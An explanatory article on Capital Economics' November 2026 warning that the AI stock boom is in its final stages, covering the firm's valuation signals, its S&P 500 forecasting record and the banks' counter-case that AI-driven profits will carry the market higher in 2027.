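# Capital Economics' November 2026 claim that the AI stock boom is in its final stages

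## What Capital Economics said and what was happening at the time

On Monday 16 November 2026 Capital Economics, an economic research firm, wrote that the AI stock boom was "in its final stages". The boom is the rise in the share prices of companies that investors expect to profit from artificial intelligence, namely makers of AI chips, owners of large data centres and developers of AI models. Joe Maher, a markets economist at the firm, pointed to a fall in the value of new shares that companies were selling, and to "investors' waning appetite for new shares of AI-firms at lofty valuations". Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, was due to hold its first public share sale that Thursday, and Maher called the sale "a key test".

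The market had peaked in early October and was already falling when Maher wrote. *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (Ma, 2026) reported a forecast by Vicky Redwood, Capital Economics' chief economic adviser. Her figures imply that by 6 November the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, was roughly 6% below that peak. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Google lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October after its search advertising grew more slowly than predicted. On 6 November, *Anthropic's $1.5 trillion IPO in doubt as AI sell-off spooks investors* (Koopman, 2026) said the sell-off could delay Anthropic's listing or force a steep cut in its valuation. Shortly afterwards, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Anthropic's share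 sale still went ahead in the week of Maher's note.

Capital Economics was founded in London in 1999 and employs more than 60 economists. It sells its research by subscription and stresses that it has no investment banking, brokerage or trading business whose interests could bias its forecasts. Most of its clients are financial companies, including some of the world's largest investment banks and wealth managers, according to *Economic Research Company*, its profile of itself.

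That independence is relevant here because some of the more optimistic forecasters had a stake in the week's big sale. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley head the list of 22 underwriters, the banks that sell a new issue to investors, on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus. Capital Economics had no underwriting fee to earn, but it does benefit from being noticed, and a striking forecast can help with that whether or not it comes true. The firm advertises itself with the slogan "Challenging Consensus".

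Capital Economics writes its notes for paying clients. Only two sentences of an earlier note, *What share issuance can tell us about the AI bubble*, are free to read. Non-subscribers therefore know the 16 November note mainly through a news article published the same morning in *Fortune*, *The AI boom hits its ‘final stages’ as Anthropic goes public* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The article quotes three short phrases from the firm, but does not give the size of the fall in share sales or the period over which Maher measured it.

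### The terms behind the claim

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which investors can trade them on an exchange. For example, a company's founders and early backers might own 900 million shares. If the company creates 100 million more and sells them at $10 each, it receives $1 billion. At that price, all one billion shares are worth $10 billion.

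Press reports gave both the amount Anthropic's IPO would raise and the company's valuation. On 16 November Lichtenberg put the amount to be raised at about $64.35 billion at the top of the price range, nearly twice what all US IPOs together had raised in the previous quarter. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Could Set AI Boom's Price as Bubble Fears Grow* (2026) put the valuation at $1.5 trillion at the final price of $83 a share. Raising $64.35 billion would not have been a record, because SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, had raised about $75 billion earlier in the year. That figure is the difference between two IPO totals published in September by Renaissance Capital (2026), a firm that tracks IPOs, which were $146 billion with SpaceX and $71 billion without it.

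Gross share issuance is the value of all the new shares that companies sell in a period, including both IPOs and sales by companies already on an exchange. ION Analytics (2026), a financial news and data service, compared SpaceX's planned $75 billion IPO with an $85 billion capital raise by Google's parent company, Alphabet, to help pay for AI.

Net share issuance is the value of the new shares companies sell minus the value of the shares they buy back or retire. Suppose companies sell $300 billion of new shares in one year and buy back $350 billion. Gross issuance is $300 billion and net issuance is minus $50 billion. If they sell $250 billion the next year and buy back only $200 billion, gross issuance falls but net issuance rises to plus $50 billion. The gap between the two measures is large in practice. *Record equity issuance shouldn't be a headwind for equity markets*, from the Swiss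 bank UBS, counted $1.2 trillion of US buybacks over twelve months and forecast that companies would buy back slightly more stock than they issued over the year, which would make net issuance slightly negative in a year of record gross issuance.

"Falling share issuance" could therefore mean either of two things, but Maher probably meant the gross figure, since the firm's earlier note on the subject described "high and rising gross equity issuance" as a warning sign that a bubble is close to bursting. The firm's warnings about rising and falling issuance can be consistent if companies rush to sell shares as a boom nears its top and buyers then tire of them, but that order of events needs its own evidence.

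Capital expenditure is spending on things a business will use for years. A company that pays $3 billion for servers has $3 billion of capital expenditure that year, even if its accounts spread the cost over the servers' five-year life. The electricity to run them is an operating cost. Most capital expenditure in the AI boom comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres and rent computing power to other businesses, such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Ma puts their expected capital expenditure for 2026 at $800 billion, double the year before, with $1 trillion or more likely in 2027.

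### Three claims in Fortune's article

Lichtenberg set Maher's claim beside two others, about jobs and about growth. They come from different people, and Maher's quoted words touch on neither.

The claim that US hiring is stuck near 50,000 jobs a month combines official data with a forecast. Employers added an average of 48,000 payroll jobs a month over the twelve months to September, according to the government's monthly survey of nonfarm employers. This is a net figure. If employers hire 5 million people in a month while 4.95 million others quit, retire or lose their jobs, the gain is 50,000. David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management forecast that the gains would stay that small. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, which could be a break in the pattern or a single good month.

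Kelly is also the source of the claim that growth will slow. He expects real gross domestic product (GDP), the country's output after adjusting for inflation, to grow by 1.6% over the next four quarters. Lichtenberg compared this with the government's first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, which put growth at a 3.4% annual rate. An annual rate is how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace, so output rose by about 0.84% in the quarter itself. Kelly expects the economy to keep growing, but by an average of about 0.4% a quarter, a little under half that pace.

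*Fortune*'s summary of the article shortens the name of Kelly's employer, J.P. Morgan Asset Management, to "JPMorgan", which could lead readers to confuse it with the bank. The asset manager invests clients' money, and Kelly, its chief global strategist, writes for investors in weekly notes such as *The Growth Drag from Policy Uncertainty* (2025). The bank has its own economists, led by Michael Feroli, who publish a separate forecast. On 2 December they and their counterparts at Bank of America and Morgan Stanley put growth in 2027 at between 1.9% and 2.5%, according to 金融界's *摩根大通等机构预计2027年美国GDP增速放缓至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资增速预计趋缓* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Feroli's team expected AI-related spending to slow only mildly. The banks' forecasts cover somewhat different periods from Kelly's four quarters, but even the lowest is above his.

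Lichtenberg tied the three claims together. Economists at Goldman Sachs had described the US economy as one of "jobless growth", meaning that output rises while employment barely does. Lichtenberg argues that the AI boom has supplied the growth, so if it ends, the country may keep only the joblessness. That could prove right, but one claim can also be true without the others. Hiring was weak for a year in which AI shares were mostly rising, so a rising market had not been enough to lift it. Kelly mainly blames a shortage of workers after the reversal of immigration policy, which a fall in share prices would not relieve. The headline also goes further than the article, describing an economy that "delivers neither jobs nor growth" although the text reports 3.4% growth and the strong October.

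### What "final stages" means

Maher's claim is about share prices, not about whether AI is still improving or useful to businesses. Redwood made the same distinction ten days earlier in the note that Ma reported, which forecast a long fall in the S&P 500 but also estimated that AI would raise US productivity by about 1% a year for several years.

These two forecasts are compatible because a share price depends on the profit investors expect, not only on whether the product works. Suppose investors pay $200 for a share, twenty times the $10 a share they expect the company to earn before long. If the profit turns out to be $6 and they still pay twenty times, the price falls 40% to $120, even though the company may have sold more AI than ever before. This could happen if competition forces companies to pass the gains from AI to customers through lower prices, or if the profit arrives years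 later than investors expected.

Data centre construction could continue after the stock boom ends. Redwood expected capital expenditure to keep rising in 2027, though more slowly, while share prices fell in anticipation of a later decline in spending.

The phrase "final stages" also gives no date, and the firm had used that or similar wording for months. In February John Higgins, its chief markets economist, forecast that the stock market bubble would burst in 2027, as Fortune (2026) reported at the time. By late June the firm was writing that "the AI rally may be approaching its final stages" and that the bubble was close to bursting, according to another Fortune (2026) report. Capital Economics titled a note of 10 September "Most indicators suggest the AI equity boom is nearing an end". In a note of 21 September, titled "The AI bubble hasn't burst yet", it commented that the rally might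 have a bit further to go. The S&P 500 peaked about two weeks later, more than three months after the June warning.

Capital Economics' wording became a little stronger, from "may be approaching" in June to "in its final stages" in November. By then, prices had been falling for about six weeks. In early December, its public page on share markets went further, describing the recent falls as the beginning of "a deeper and longer-lasting drawdown". But the firm didn't say how long the final stage would last. It could be a few weeks or a year, so almost any path of prices short of a long new rise would fit the claim. The firm's dated forecasts are easier to check, especially Redwood's figure for the S&P 500 at the end of 2027.

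## Capital Economics' argument and its forecasting record

James Reilly, a senior markets economist at Capital Economics, set out the firm's case in a note of 10 September 2026, about four weeks before the market peaked. He listed the conditions he associates with the last part of a bubble and found that most were at or close to levels seen before earlier market peaks. He concluded that the data fitted a "late-stage bubble", as Ma reported in *Stocks are in a late-stage bubble and poised to crash 21%* (2026).

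The list contained five signs. Share prices were very high compared with profits and with the return on government bonds. A few companies made up an extreme share of the market's value. Companies were selling many new shares, which in the past had meant that the end was months rather than years away. Analysts' forecasts of profit growth over the next twelve months were as high as at the peak of the dotcom bubble, the boom in internet shares that ended in 2000. Finally, Reilly doubted that AI investment could continue at its current scale, because analysts expected the largest hyperscalers to have negative free cash flow in 2027, meaning that their capital expenditure would exceed the cash their businesses generated.

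### Valuation

The usual test of whether a share is expensive is its price-earnings ratio, the share price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. But profits may be unusually high at the top of a boom, which makes the ratio look low just when shares are riskiest. The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE), which the Yale economist Robert Shiller popularized, instead divides the price by average inflation-adjusted profit per share over the previous ten years. If a share costs $100 and the company earned $5 a share last year but averaged $2.50 over the decade, the ordinary ratio is 20 and the CAPE is 40.

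The S&P 500 was in roughly that position in June 2026. John Higgins of Capital Economics put its CAPE above 40, according to Investing.com's report *Stretched S&P 500 valuations may point to late-stage AI boom, strategist says* (2026). The record, set in December 1999, is about 44. Shares looked cheaper relative to the profits analysts expected over the next twelve months. The index stood at about 21 times those profits, compared with more than 24 times at the dotcom peak.

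The choice of measure also changes the explanation of the boom. By the CAPE, just over two-thirds of the index's rise since early 2023 came from investors paying more for each dollar of profit. By the profit that analysts expect over the next three years, that share is about 13%, and nearly all of the rise came from better profit prospects.

Higgins gives the CAPE more weight, mainly because he doubts that the recent growth in profits can last. He also points out that spending on technology is high relative to GDP and the market value of US companies is near a record relative to their net worth. But a high CAPE is a strong warning only to someone who already expects profits to disappoint. If profits hold up, the ten-year average will catch up with them and the CAPE will fall even if share prices don't. If profits drop back, shares that seemed to cost 21 times profits will turn out to have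 cost much more.

Higgins had made this point himself in March. He told Rogelberg for *One AI bubble has already burst* (2026) that, by the ordinary price-earnings ratio, there was "an argument that the bubble has burst", because the ratio for big technology companies had fallen to its lowest since the pandemic. He suspected that the bubble was now "in the earnings themselves", which he called quite rare. The firm has based its case on that suspicion since then.

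Reilly also compared shares with US government bonds, or Treasuries. The reasoning is that investors should want a higher return from shares than from safe bonds, so a small gap suggests that shares are expensive. One version is the excess CAPE yield, which Higgins used in June. It is the inverse of the CAPE, or average profit as a percentage of price, minus the yield on ten-year Treasuries after inflation. If investors pay $40 for each $1 of average profit, the profit is 2.5% of the price.

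The ten-year Treasury yielded 4.97% on 11 September, the day after Reilly's note. If inflation averages 2.5% over the decade, the real yield is about 2.5%, and the excess yield on shares is about zero. In early 2000 the excess yield was roughly minus 2%, because average profit was about 2.3% of the share price and inflation-protected Treasuries yielded a little over 4%. So on this rough calculation shares were expensive compared with bonds, but less so than in 2000. Reilly considered the comparison near its dotcom extreme, but he may have used a different measure. Higgins used the excess CAPE yield to forecast returns over the next decade, and it is much less useful for forecasting a single year.

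### Concentration in a few companies

The S&P 500 weights each company by its market value, so the largest companies move it most. The ten largest made up about 27% of the index at the peak in March 2000 and about 40% by late 2025. If the ten largest all fell by 30% and the other companies did not move, the index would lose about 8% with the March 2000 weights and 12% with the late 2025 weights.

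The S&P 500's moves can hide what most of its stocks are doing. On 15 July 2025 more than 90% of the stocks in the index fell, yet the index lost only about 0.4% because Nvidia and a few other giants held it up, according to a Capital Economics note that Investing.com covered in *S&P 500 likely to get back on the straight and narrow* (2025). On 4 December 2026 the index fell about 1.5% although more of its stocks rose than fell, as the Associated Press reported in *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

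The rally was narrow up to its peak. On 6 October the S&P 500 closed above 7,800 for the first time, but the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 large companies, was still about 5% below its August high, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026). Gains were uneven even among AI companies. In June, Reilly wrote that chip makers "have been the only game in town", and that the market would be in big trouble if they began to struggle too, as Ma reported in *AI boom may be on its last legs amid stock volatility* (2026). It was a good warning, since Nvidia's shares fell 14% on 20 November, the worst day of the autumn sell-off, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026).

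But concentration measures fragility, not whether the largest companies are overpriced. Technology companies and the "Magnificent Seven" tech giants accounted for nearly half of the profits that analysts expected from the whole index over the following year, according to Bank of America figures reported by 葛 (2026) in *美银看好标普明年底升至7800点，AI资本开支退潮成美国经济最大变数*. By contrast, the extreme valuations of the late 1990s were in a narrow group of unprofitable technology companies, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *The stock market bubble will burst in 2027*.

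High profits are less reassuring if they all depend on the same source of spending. Chip makers earn much of their money from hyperscalers' spending on data centres, so a cut in that spending would reduce chip makers' profits and the price investors will pay for each dollar of profit at the same time.

### When the firm expected the end, 2022 to 2025

Capital Economics was pessimistic about shares before the AI boom began. In July 2022 it predicted that the S&P 500 would fall further by the end of 2023, as Fazal reported in *Capital Economics issues a grim prediction for where stocks will end 2022* (2022). That October it set a target of 3,800 for the end of 2023, according to a list of forecasts compiled by Sam Ro, who writes the investment newsletter TKer. In spring 2023, after several US banks had failed, the firm's *The US stock market is not braced for a recession* forecast a recession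 and a low of 3,500 for the index around the third quarter.

In June 2023, Capital Economics concluded that history supported its forecast that the year's "remarkably narrow rally" would run out of steam, according to its own summary of the note. A narrow rally is also one of the signs Reilly listed three years later. The S&P 500 was at about 4,280 when the note was published. It ended the year at 4,770 and later exceeded 7,800, with the rally still narrow.

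The firm changed its mind about AI later that month. On 27 June 2023, Higgins, Reilly and another colleague wrote in *The implications of AI hype for asset returns* that the makings of an AI-fuelled bubble seemed to be in place and that such bubbles "can inflate for years before bursting". They still expected shares to falter for the rest of 2023 as recession hit, then have "a rip-roaring 2024". The recession did not come and the index rose about 10% over the rest of 2023, but they were right about 2024.

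For the next three years the firm was one of the market's optimists. Its February 2024 target of 5,500 for the end of that year was the highest on Wall Street, according to Business Insider's *Stocks are in a bubble that will keep inflating until 2025* (2024). Capital Economics called the market a bubble early on but told its clients to expect it to grow, and it did. This record distinguishes its recent warnings from those of forecasters who predict a crash every year and are bound to be right eventually.

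The firm was less successful at saying when the bubble would end:

- Its outlook for 2024, *Why we expect the S&P 500 to soar in 2024*, said that a bubble was unlikely to burst until the end of 2025.
- In May 2024 Higgins thought that a correction could come as early as the end of 2025, according to The Wealth Advisor, though he called precise timing "impossible".
- In July 2024 Neil Shearing, the firm's chief economist, predicted that the index would peak at 7,000 in 2025, as reported in Business Insider's *AI will power the S&P 500 another 27% higher* (2024).
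- Reilly and his colleague Diana Iovanel expected a peak of 6,500 in 2025 and a burst in 2026, according to Arabian Business.
- By late 2025 Capital Economics expected the rally to last through 2026, with no correction until 2027.

Over about two years, Capital Economics pushed back its expected end of the boom by roughly two years. The firm had good reason to change its forecast as new evidence came in, but an investor who relied on the original date would have sold far too early.

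Capital Economics was also right about the direction of the market and roughly right about its level, but partly wrong about why it would rise. In February 2024 Higgins forecast that the index would be at 6,500 at the end of 2025, assuming that investors would again pay dotcom-era multiples while expected profits rose only modestly. The index was then at about 5,000, or 20 times the next year's expected profits. By June 2026 it had risen by nearly half, but the multiple had reached only 21, so nearly all of the gain came from higher expected profits. That is a reason for caution about the firm's current forecast, which depends on profits falling short.

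### From 2027 to "final stages"

In late 2025 Jonas Goltermann, the firm's deputy chief markets economist, argued that the bubble was unlikely to burst in 2026, according to Sharecafe's *Capital Economics: AI Boom Not Bursting Soon*. He said technology profits were strong and valuations were below their dotcom peak, especially compared with bonds. He also said AI investment was still at an early stage, with companies continually raising their spending plans. A December 2025 note, *A closer look at the tech boom in EM equities*, repeated the firm's forecast that the bubble would burst in 2027.

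Within a year, all three of Goltermann's reasons for optimism had become warning signs on Reilly's list. Some of this reflects real changes, such as a rise in bond yields that made shares look worse in comparison. But Goltermann had said that rising investment supported the rally, while Reilly saw the same spending as a danger because it was using up the hyperscalers' cash. Both can be true at different points in a boom, so the firm needs to say how much spending is too much. Its main attempt to do so is Vicky Redwood's estimate of the revenue that AI companies would need.

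On 20 February 2026 Higgins compared the market with 1999. The shares of smaller companies had begun to beat those of large ones, as they had about 11 months before the dotcom bubble burst. He again forecast that the next bubble would burst in 2027, but admitted that the shift towards smaller companies "barely registers" against the market's long rise.

The firm's tone changed in June. On the 16th, Higgins suggested that the rally might be in its "blow-off" phase, a last steep rise before a crash. A week later, a comment by the South Korean chip maker SK Hynix about slowing part of its AI memory business set off a global fall in share prices. Reilly saw the sharpness of the fall as "evidence of excessive froth". In its first "final stages" warning, on 25 June, the firm forecast that the S&P 500 would rise to 8,250 by the end of 2026 and then fall 21% to 6,500 by the end of 2027.

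Reilly repeated both targets on 10 September. Four days later Higgins saw "plenty of signs" of a late-stage bubble, but the firm's "best guess" was still that it would begin to burst in 2027, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* So when the market peaked in October, the firm expected at least three more months of gains.

Capital Economics did not recognise the peak immediately. In the first days of November, its public *Equities* page still attributed the market's recent troubles mainly to rising bond yields rather than to new doubts about technology companies. The firm wrote there that the AI boom was "increasingly on borrowed time", but that technology-heavy markets "may continue to outperform over the next few months". On 6 November, Redwood forecast that the S&P 500 would end 2027 about 12% below its level at the time and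 17% below its October peak. Maher's note on the "final stages" followed on 16 November.

By early December the firm had rewritten its *Equities* page. It now described the recent falls as "tech-driven" and said markets had "further to fall" because profits would disappoint investors in 2027. It expected the US, South Korean and Taiwanese markets to do worse than others, and no longer suggested that they might do well for a few more months.

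### The forecasts against the index

The S&P 500 closed at a record 7,822.72 on 6 October, at or very near its peak, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes at a Fresh Record, Up 0.6% to 7,822* (2026). The index was about 6% lower by 6 November, and then fell for seven trading days in a row. The largest of these falls, 3.7%, came on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. According to the Associated Press's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026), AI shares had produced most of the year's gains and were now driving the slide.

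The index closed that day at about 6,900. This figure follows from Ma's *Stock market correction?* (2026), which described one investor's forecast of 10,000 as a 45% gain. The index was then about 12% below its peak, which meets the usual definition of a correction, a fall of at least 10%.

The index soon recovered much of the loss. On Monday 23 November it jumped to about 7,240 after Jensen Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive, judging by figures in CFi.CN's *策略师预测AI驱动下标普500到2027年涨12.6%* (2026). It reached 7,406 on 3 December. The next day it fell 1.47% to 7,297.07 after reports that Nvidia would delay a quarterly filing and that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). That left it 6.7% below the peak.

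The table compares the firm's main forecasts for the S&P 500 with the results.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 3,800 at the end of 2023 | 4,770, so the forecast was 20% too low |
| Spring 2023 | A low of 3,500 around the third quarter of 2023 | The index stayed above 4,200 all quarter |
| February 2024 | 5,500 at the end of 2024 | 5,882, so the forecast was 6% too low |
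| February 2024 | 6,500 at the end of 2025 | 6,846, so the forecast was 5% too low |
| Early 2025 | 7,000 at the end of 2025 | 6,846, so the forecast was 2% too high |
| June 2026 | 8,250 at the end of 2026 | 7,297 on 4 December, 953 points short |
| June 2026 | 6,500 at the end of 2027 | Not yet known |

The forecasts for the ends of 2024 and 2025 were good, particularly those made almost two years ahead. The firm raised its end-2024 target to 6,000 during the year and later called that forecast "pretty much on the money" in *Why we expect the S&P 500 to thrive in 2025*. The February figure is a fairer test because it came much earlier, though it was slightly less accurate.

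The firm also won an award from LSEG, a financial data company, for the most accurate forecasts in Reuters polls in 2023, and won it again the next year. According to Capital Economics' announcement, the 2023 award covered 11 share indices around the world, so the firm could have won it even if its S&P 500 forecasts were poor that year.

Capital Economics' successful forecasts were of market rises. In the table, the only falls it predicted before 2026 were those of 2023, and they did not happen. This is too little evidence to show that the firm is bad at predicting falls, but its good record in 2024 and 2025 is weak evidence that it can spot a peak.

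The firm's target of 8,250 for the end of 2026 will almost certainly be wrong, because the index would have to gain 13% in the last weeks of December. The index was 5% short even at its October peak, so the final surge that the firm expected in June was much smaller than forecast or ended sooner.

The index could still fall to the 6,500 target. That would be a drop of 10.9% from the close on 4 December, about half the 21% in the original forecast, because the index never reached the peak the firm had forecast. At the low of 20 November, a further fall of only 6% would have reached the target.

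Capital Economics does not seem to have announced a change to either target. Redwood's forecast of 6 November amounts to the same 6,500, since 17% below the October peak is about 6,490. The 8,250 target seems to have lapsed, since it would require a 13% gain by the end of the year, which is hard to reconcile with the firm's view that shares have "further to fall".

Selling on the June warning would have made little difference to an investor by 4 December. The index was at about 7,370 when the firm issued the warning and at 7,297 on 4 December. Someone who sold in June and stayed out of the market missed a 6% rise to the October peak but avoided the slightly larger fall that followed.

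### How well the signs can date a peak

Capital Economics gave no date for the "final stages", but events could still prove the firm wrong, because it has forecast a level for the S&P 500 at the end of 2027 and its December wording rules out a quick recovery. If the index sets a new record in the first half of 2027, the autumn's falls were not the start of a "longer-lasting drawdown". If it ends 2027 above 7,300, the forecast of further falls from here will have failed.

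Reilly's signs are harder to test. He reports that they were at similar levels before past peaks, but judging their usefulness would also require knowing how often they reached those levels with no peak soon after. Few bubbles have been this large, so any such count would rest on a handful of cases. The signs also overlap. When the shares of a few large companies rise quickly, valuations go up, the index becomes more concentrated and selling new shares becomes more attractive. Three of the five signs could therefore appear together simply because AI shares have risen a lot.

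The late 1990s show how long a market can stay expensive. On 5 December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high. The S&P 500 closed that day at 744. It then more than doubled, peaking at 1,527 on 24 March 2000. Even at the bottom of the crash that followed, on 9 October 2002, it closed at 777, slightly higher than on the day of the speech.

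The CAPE gave a better signal, but it was still early. It first passed 40 around the start of 1999, when the index was near 1,250. The index rose about 22% over the next 14 months before the crash began. An investor who sold when the CAPE reached 40 would have missed that rise, but could have bought again in October 2002, almost four years later, for 38% less.

Higgins compared early 2026 to April 1999, when small companies began to outperform. The S&P 500 ended that month at 1,335 and gained another 14% before its peak. The recent shift to small companies began in late 2025, and the index peaked in October 2026. If that was the end of the boom, the time from shift to peak was about as long as in the earlier case. But this is only one precedent, and Lichtenberg pointed out in February that similar shifts had often happened without a crash. Higgins did not rely on the timing, since he forecast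 a burst in 2027.

The S&P 500 could fall as far as Capital Economics predicts without the AI boom being over. A fall to 6,500 would leave the index 17% below its peak. It lost 19% between February and April 2025, during the alarm over US tariffs, and within months the AI boom had lifted it to new records. In the dotcom crash it lost 49%. Redwood expects "considerably larger falls in tech-heavy indices", and those would be better evidence that the boom had ended, especially if AI shares were still well below their 2026 highs at the end of 2027.

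## The case that the boom has further to run

Most large banks expect the S&P 500 to set new records in 2027. The eleven forecasts in Reuters' *Major brokerages see S&P 500 index extending gains in 2027* (2026) average 8,591 for the end of that year, about 18% above the close on 4 December. Deutsche Bank forecasts 9,000, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley 8,700, and JPMorgan 8,200. UBS has two forecasts, 8,900 from its research arm and 8,200 from its wealth management arm. Capital Economics' target is 6,500.

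On 8 November, after a week of heavy selling, Ed Yardeni, an economist who runs his own market research firm, and his colleague Toby Hearst called the backlash against AI "a speed bump, not a roadblock". Yardeni (2026), in *GLOBAL MARKETS CALL*, did not deny that shares had been too expensive, since the note's full title says that air was coming out of an AI bubble. JPMorgan's outlook of 2 December was more confident, describing the AI "supercycle" as far from over and naming higher interest rates as the main danger, according to 中金在线's *摩根大通2027年展望* (2026), a Chinese news report.

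These forecasters were once less optimistic than Capital Economics. 金融界's *小摩上调标普500目标价* (2026) reports that in June JPMorgan's head of global markets strategy, Dubravko Lakos-Bujas, raised his S&P 500 target for the end of 2026 to 7,800. Yardeni's target, in an earlier Yardeni QuickTakes note, was 7,700. Capital Economics was then forecasting 8,250. The two sides disagree about 2027, mainly over profits.

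### Large profits and cheaper shares

Optimists argue mainly that this boom, unlike the dotcom boom, rests on large profits. Stephen Parker of JPMorgan Private Bank said in June that the year's rally had been "entirely earnings driven" (Cooper, 2026, *JPMorgan*).

Expected profits have grown faster than share prices. In the year to early July the S&P 500 rose 20%, but the ratio of its price to the profits analysts expected over the next twelve months fell from 22.4 to 20.5, according to FX168's *AI狂潮掩盖危险信号* (2026). That implies expected profits rose by about 31%. By the start of November the ratio was about 19, a fifth below its peak. Nvidia's was in the mid-teens, roughly half its 2025 high, according to MarketWatch's *This is the biggest threat to the AI-powered bull market* (2026).

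A lower multiple can mean that shares are a bargain or that investors don't believe the profit forecasts. Strategists at the French bank Société Générale instead attribute the fall in multiples during 2026 to a one-percentage-point rise in ten-year bond yields, a stronger dollar and a 50% rise in the oil price. They expect these pressures to ease in 2027, which would let investors pay more for each dollar of profit again. Ro (2026) collected this forecast and eleven others in *Wall Street's 2027 outlook for the stock market*. He sensed reluctance in the tone of many of them, and thought this was because profit forecasts pointed to an improving outlook and valuations to a worsening one.

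The targets on Ro's list depend on both expected profits and how much investors will pay for them. JPMorgan expects the companies in the index to earn $430 per share in 2027 and investors to pay 19 times that, which gives about 8,200. Bank of America and Morgan Stanley both expect $420, but Morgan Stanley's target is 8,700 and Bank of America's is 7,800 because Morgan Stanley expects investors to pay nearly 21 times profits and Bank of America expects less than 19.

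At 19 times profits, Capital Economics' forecast of 6,500 for the index implies profits of about $342 per share, 20% less than JPMorgan expects for 2027. EconoTimes' *Deutsche Bank Sees S&P 500 at 9,000 by 2027* (2026) reported that Deutsche Bank expects profits to rise 19% to $430 per share in 2027. That implies about $361 for 2026, so $342 would be about 5% below the 2026 level. The index could also reach 6,500 with profits at $430 if the multiple fell to 15. Slower profit growth would therefore not be enough by itself; either profits would have to fall or investors would have to become much more pessimistic about the years after 2027.

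### Growing use of AI

AI models are still improving quickly and businesses are paying more for them. In June the research firm Continuum Economics reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue was up 500% since the start of the year. Continuum Economics' *Equities Outlook* expressed little concern about the price of technology shares as long as the AI developers kept growing fast, and forecast 8,200 for the S&P 500 at the end of 2027. Deutsche Bank found that productivity was rising faster in industries that use AI heavily, according to 金融界's *AI撑增长、风险暗中发酵* (2026).

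This argument is good evidence that AI spending serves real customers. It is a weaker reason to expect share prices to rise, because investors already know that AI use is growing, and prices already reflect much of the growth to come. Citi's strategists expect the index to rise to 8,300, but they wrote that the main beneficiaries of AI construction were "well identified and priced accordingly".

### How the boom can inflate profits

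The main objection to the argument from profits is that the boom itself may be producing those profits. When one company buys AI equipment from another, the seller records its profit at once, while the buyer deducts the cost from its own profit over several years, as depreciation.

Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of servers and expects to use them for five years. The servers cost the chip maker $4 billion to produce, so it reports a $6 billion profit. The cloud company pays the $10 billion upfront but deducts only $2 billion from its first-year profit. The sale therefore adds $4 billion to the two companies' combined profit that year, before anyone has paid to use the servers.

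The table continues the example. The cloud company doubles its spending twice, then raises it by 25%, then holds it steady. All figures are in billions of dollars and leave out what customers pay to use the servers.

| Year | Spending on servers | Chip maker's profit | Cloud company's depreciation | Effect on combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 6 | +6 |
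| 3 | 40 | 24 | 14 | +10 |
| 4 | 50 | 30 | 24 | +6 |
| 5 | 50 | 30 | 34 | −4 |

Spending never falls in this example, and it reaches a new high in year 4. But its effect on combined profit shrinks that year and turns negative in year 5, and only revenue from customers can make up the difference.

Growth in the hyperscalers' capital expenditure is also forecast to slow, from roughly 100% in 2026 to about 25% in 2027. Most of the chip makers and hyperscalers are in the S&P 500, so the index's profits gained from the acceleration and will suffer from the slowdown. According to Ro, strategists at the banks expect depreciation to weigh increasingly on profits in 2027, and at least a few admit that profit forecasts may be too high.

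### The fear of an "earnings bubble"

In early July analysts expected S&P 500 profits to rise 25% over the coming year, and some investors feared an "earnings bubble", according to The Irish Times' *Surging Wall Street profit forecasts fuel fears of ‘earnings bubble’* (2026). Estimates of the next year's profits had risen by almost 20% in six months, the biggest jump since 2021, the Brazilian business site NeoFeed reported. Ben Inker of the investment firm GMO said that forecasts had never risen so fast except during the recovery from a crash.

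Lakos-Bujas had noticed the same thing about a week earlier and treated it as good news. He told clients that analysts rarely raised their forecasts so widely except after a recession or a major shock, and that JPMorgan had been too conservative. He also said the increase matched the near-doubling of AI capital expenditure. Optimists see that match as an explanation for profit growth, but Inker's side sees it as the problem, because profits that come from a surge in spending may not last once the surge ends.

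By December analysts expected profits to have grown about 34% in 2026 and to grow about 16% in 2027. The 16% is not necessarily a downgrade from July's 25%, which covered a period that included the second half of 2026. Companies have already earned most of their 2026 profits, so anyone who dismissed the forecasts was wrong about that year. It is still unclear whether companies can sustain and increase those profits.

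MarketWatch reported that just five companies would supply 68% of the growth expected in 2027: Nvidia, Micron, Broadcom, Sandisk and the drug maker Merck. The first four make chips, and their customers include the hyperscalers whose spending is about to slow. Five of the "Magnificent Seven" had reported third-quarter results by the end of October, generally below analysts' expectations. The group was on course for slower profit growth than the rest of the index for the first time since late 2022. An optimist could reply that profit growth is also spreading to more companies.

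John Higgins of Capital Economics expects the surge in profits to partly reverse in 2027. Two of the reasons he gave MarketWatch are unrelated to depreciation. Large US companies have earned much of their revenue abroad, but sellers of AI services may not be able to make money in markets such as China. And the share of company income that goes to owners is already near a record, so profits cannot easily keep growing at the expense of wages.

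To gauge how unusual recent profits are, analysts at the investment bank Panmure Liberum calculated that the CAPE, which was about 41 in July, would have been 67.6 if profit growth had been closer to normal. That figure is probably too high, because it implies cutting ten-year average profits by almost 40%, much more than removing one exceptional year would.

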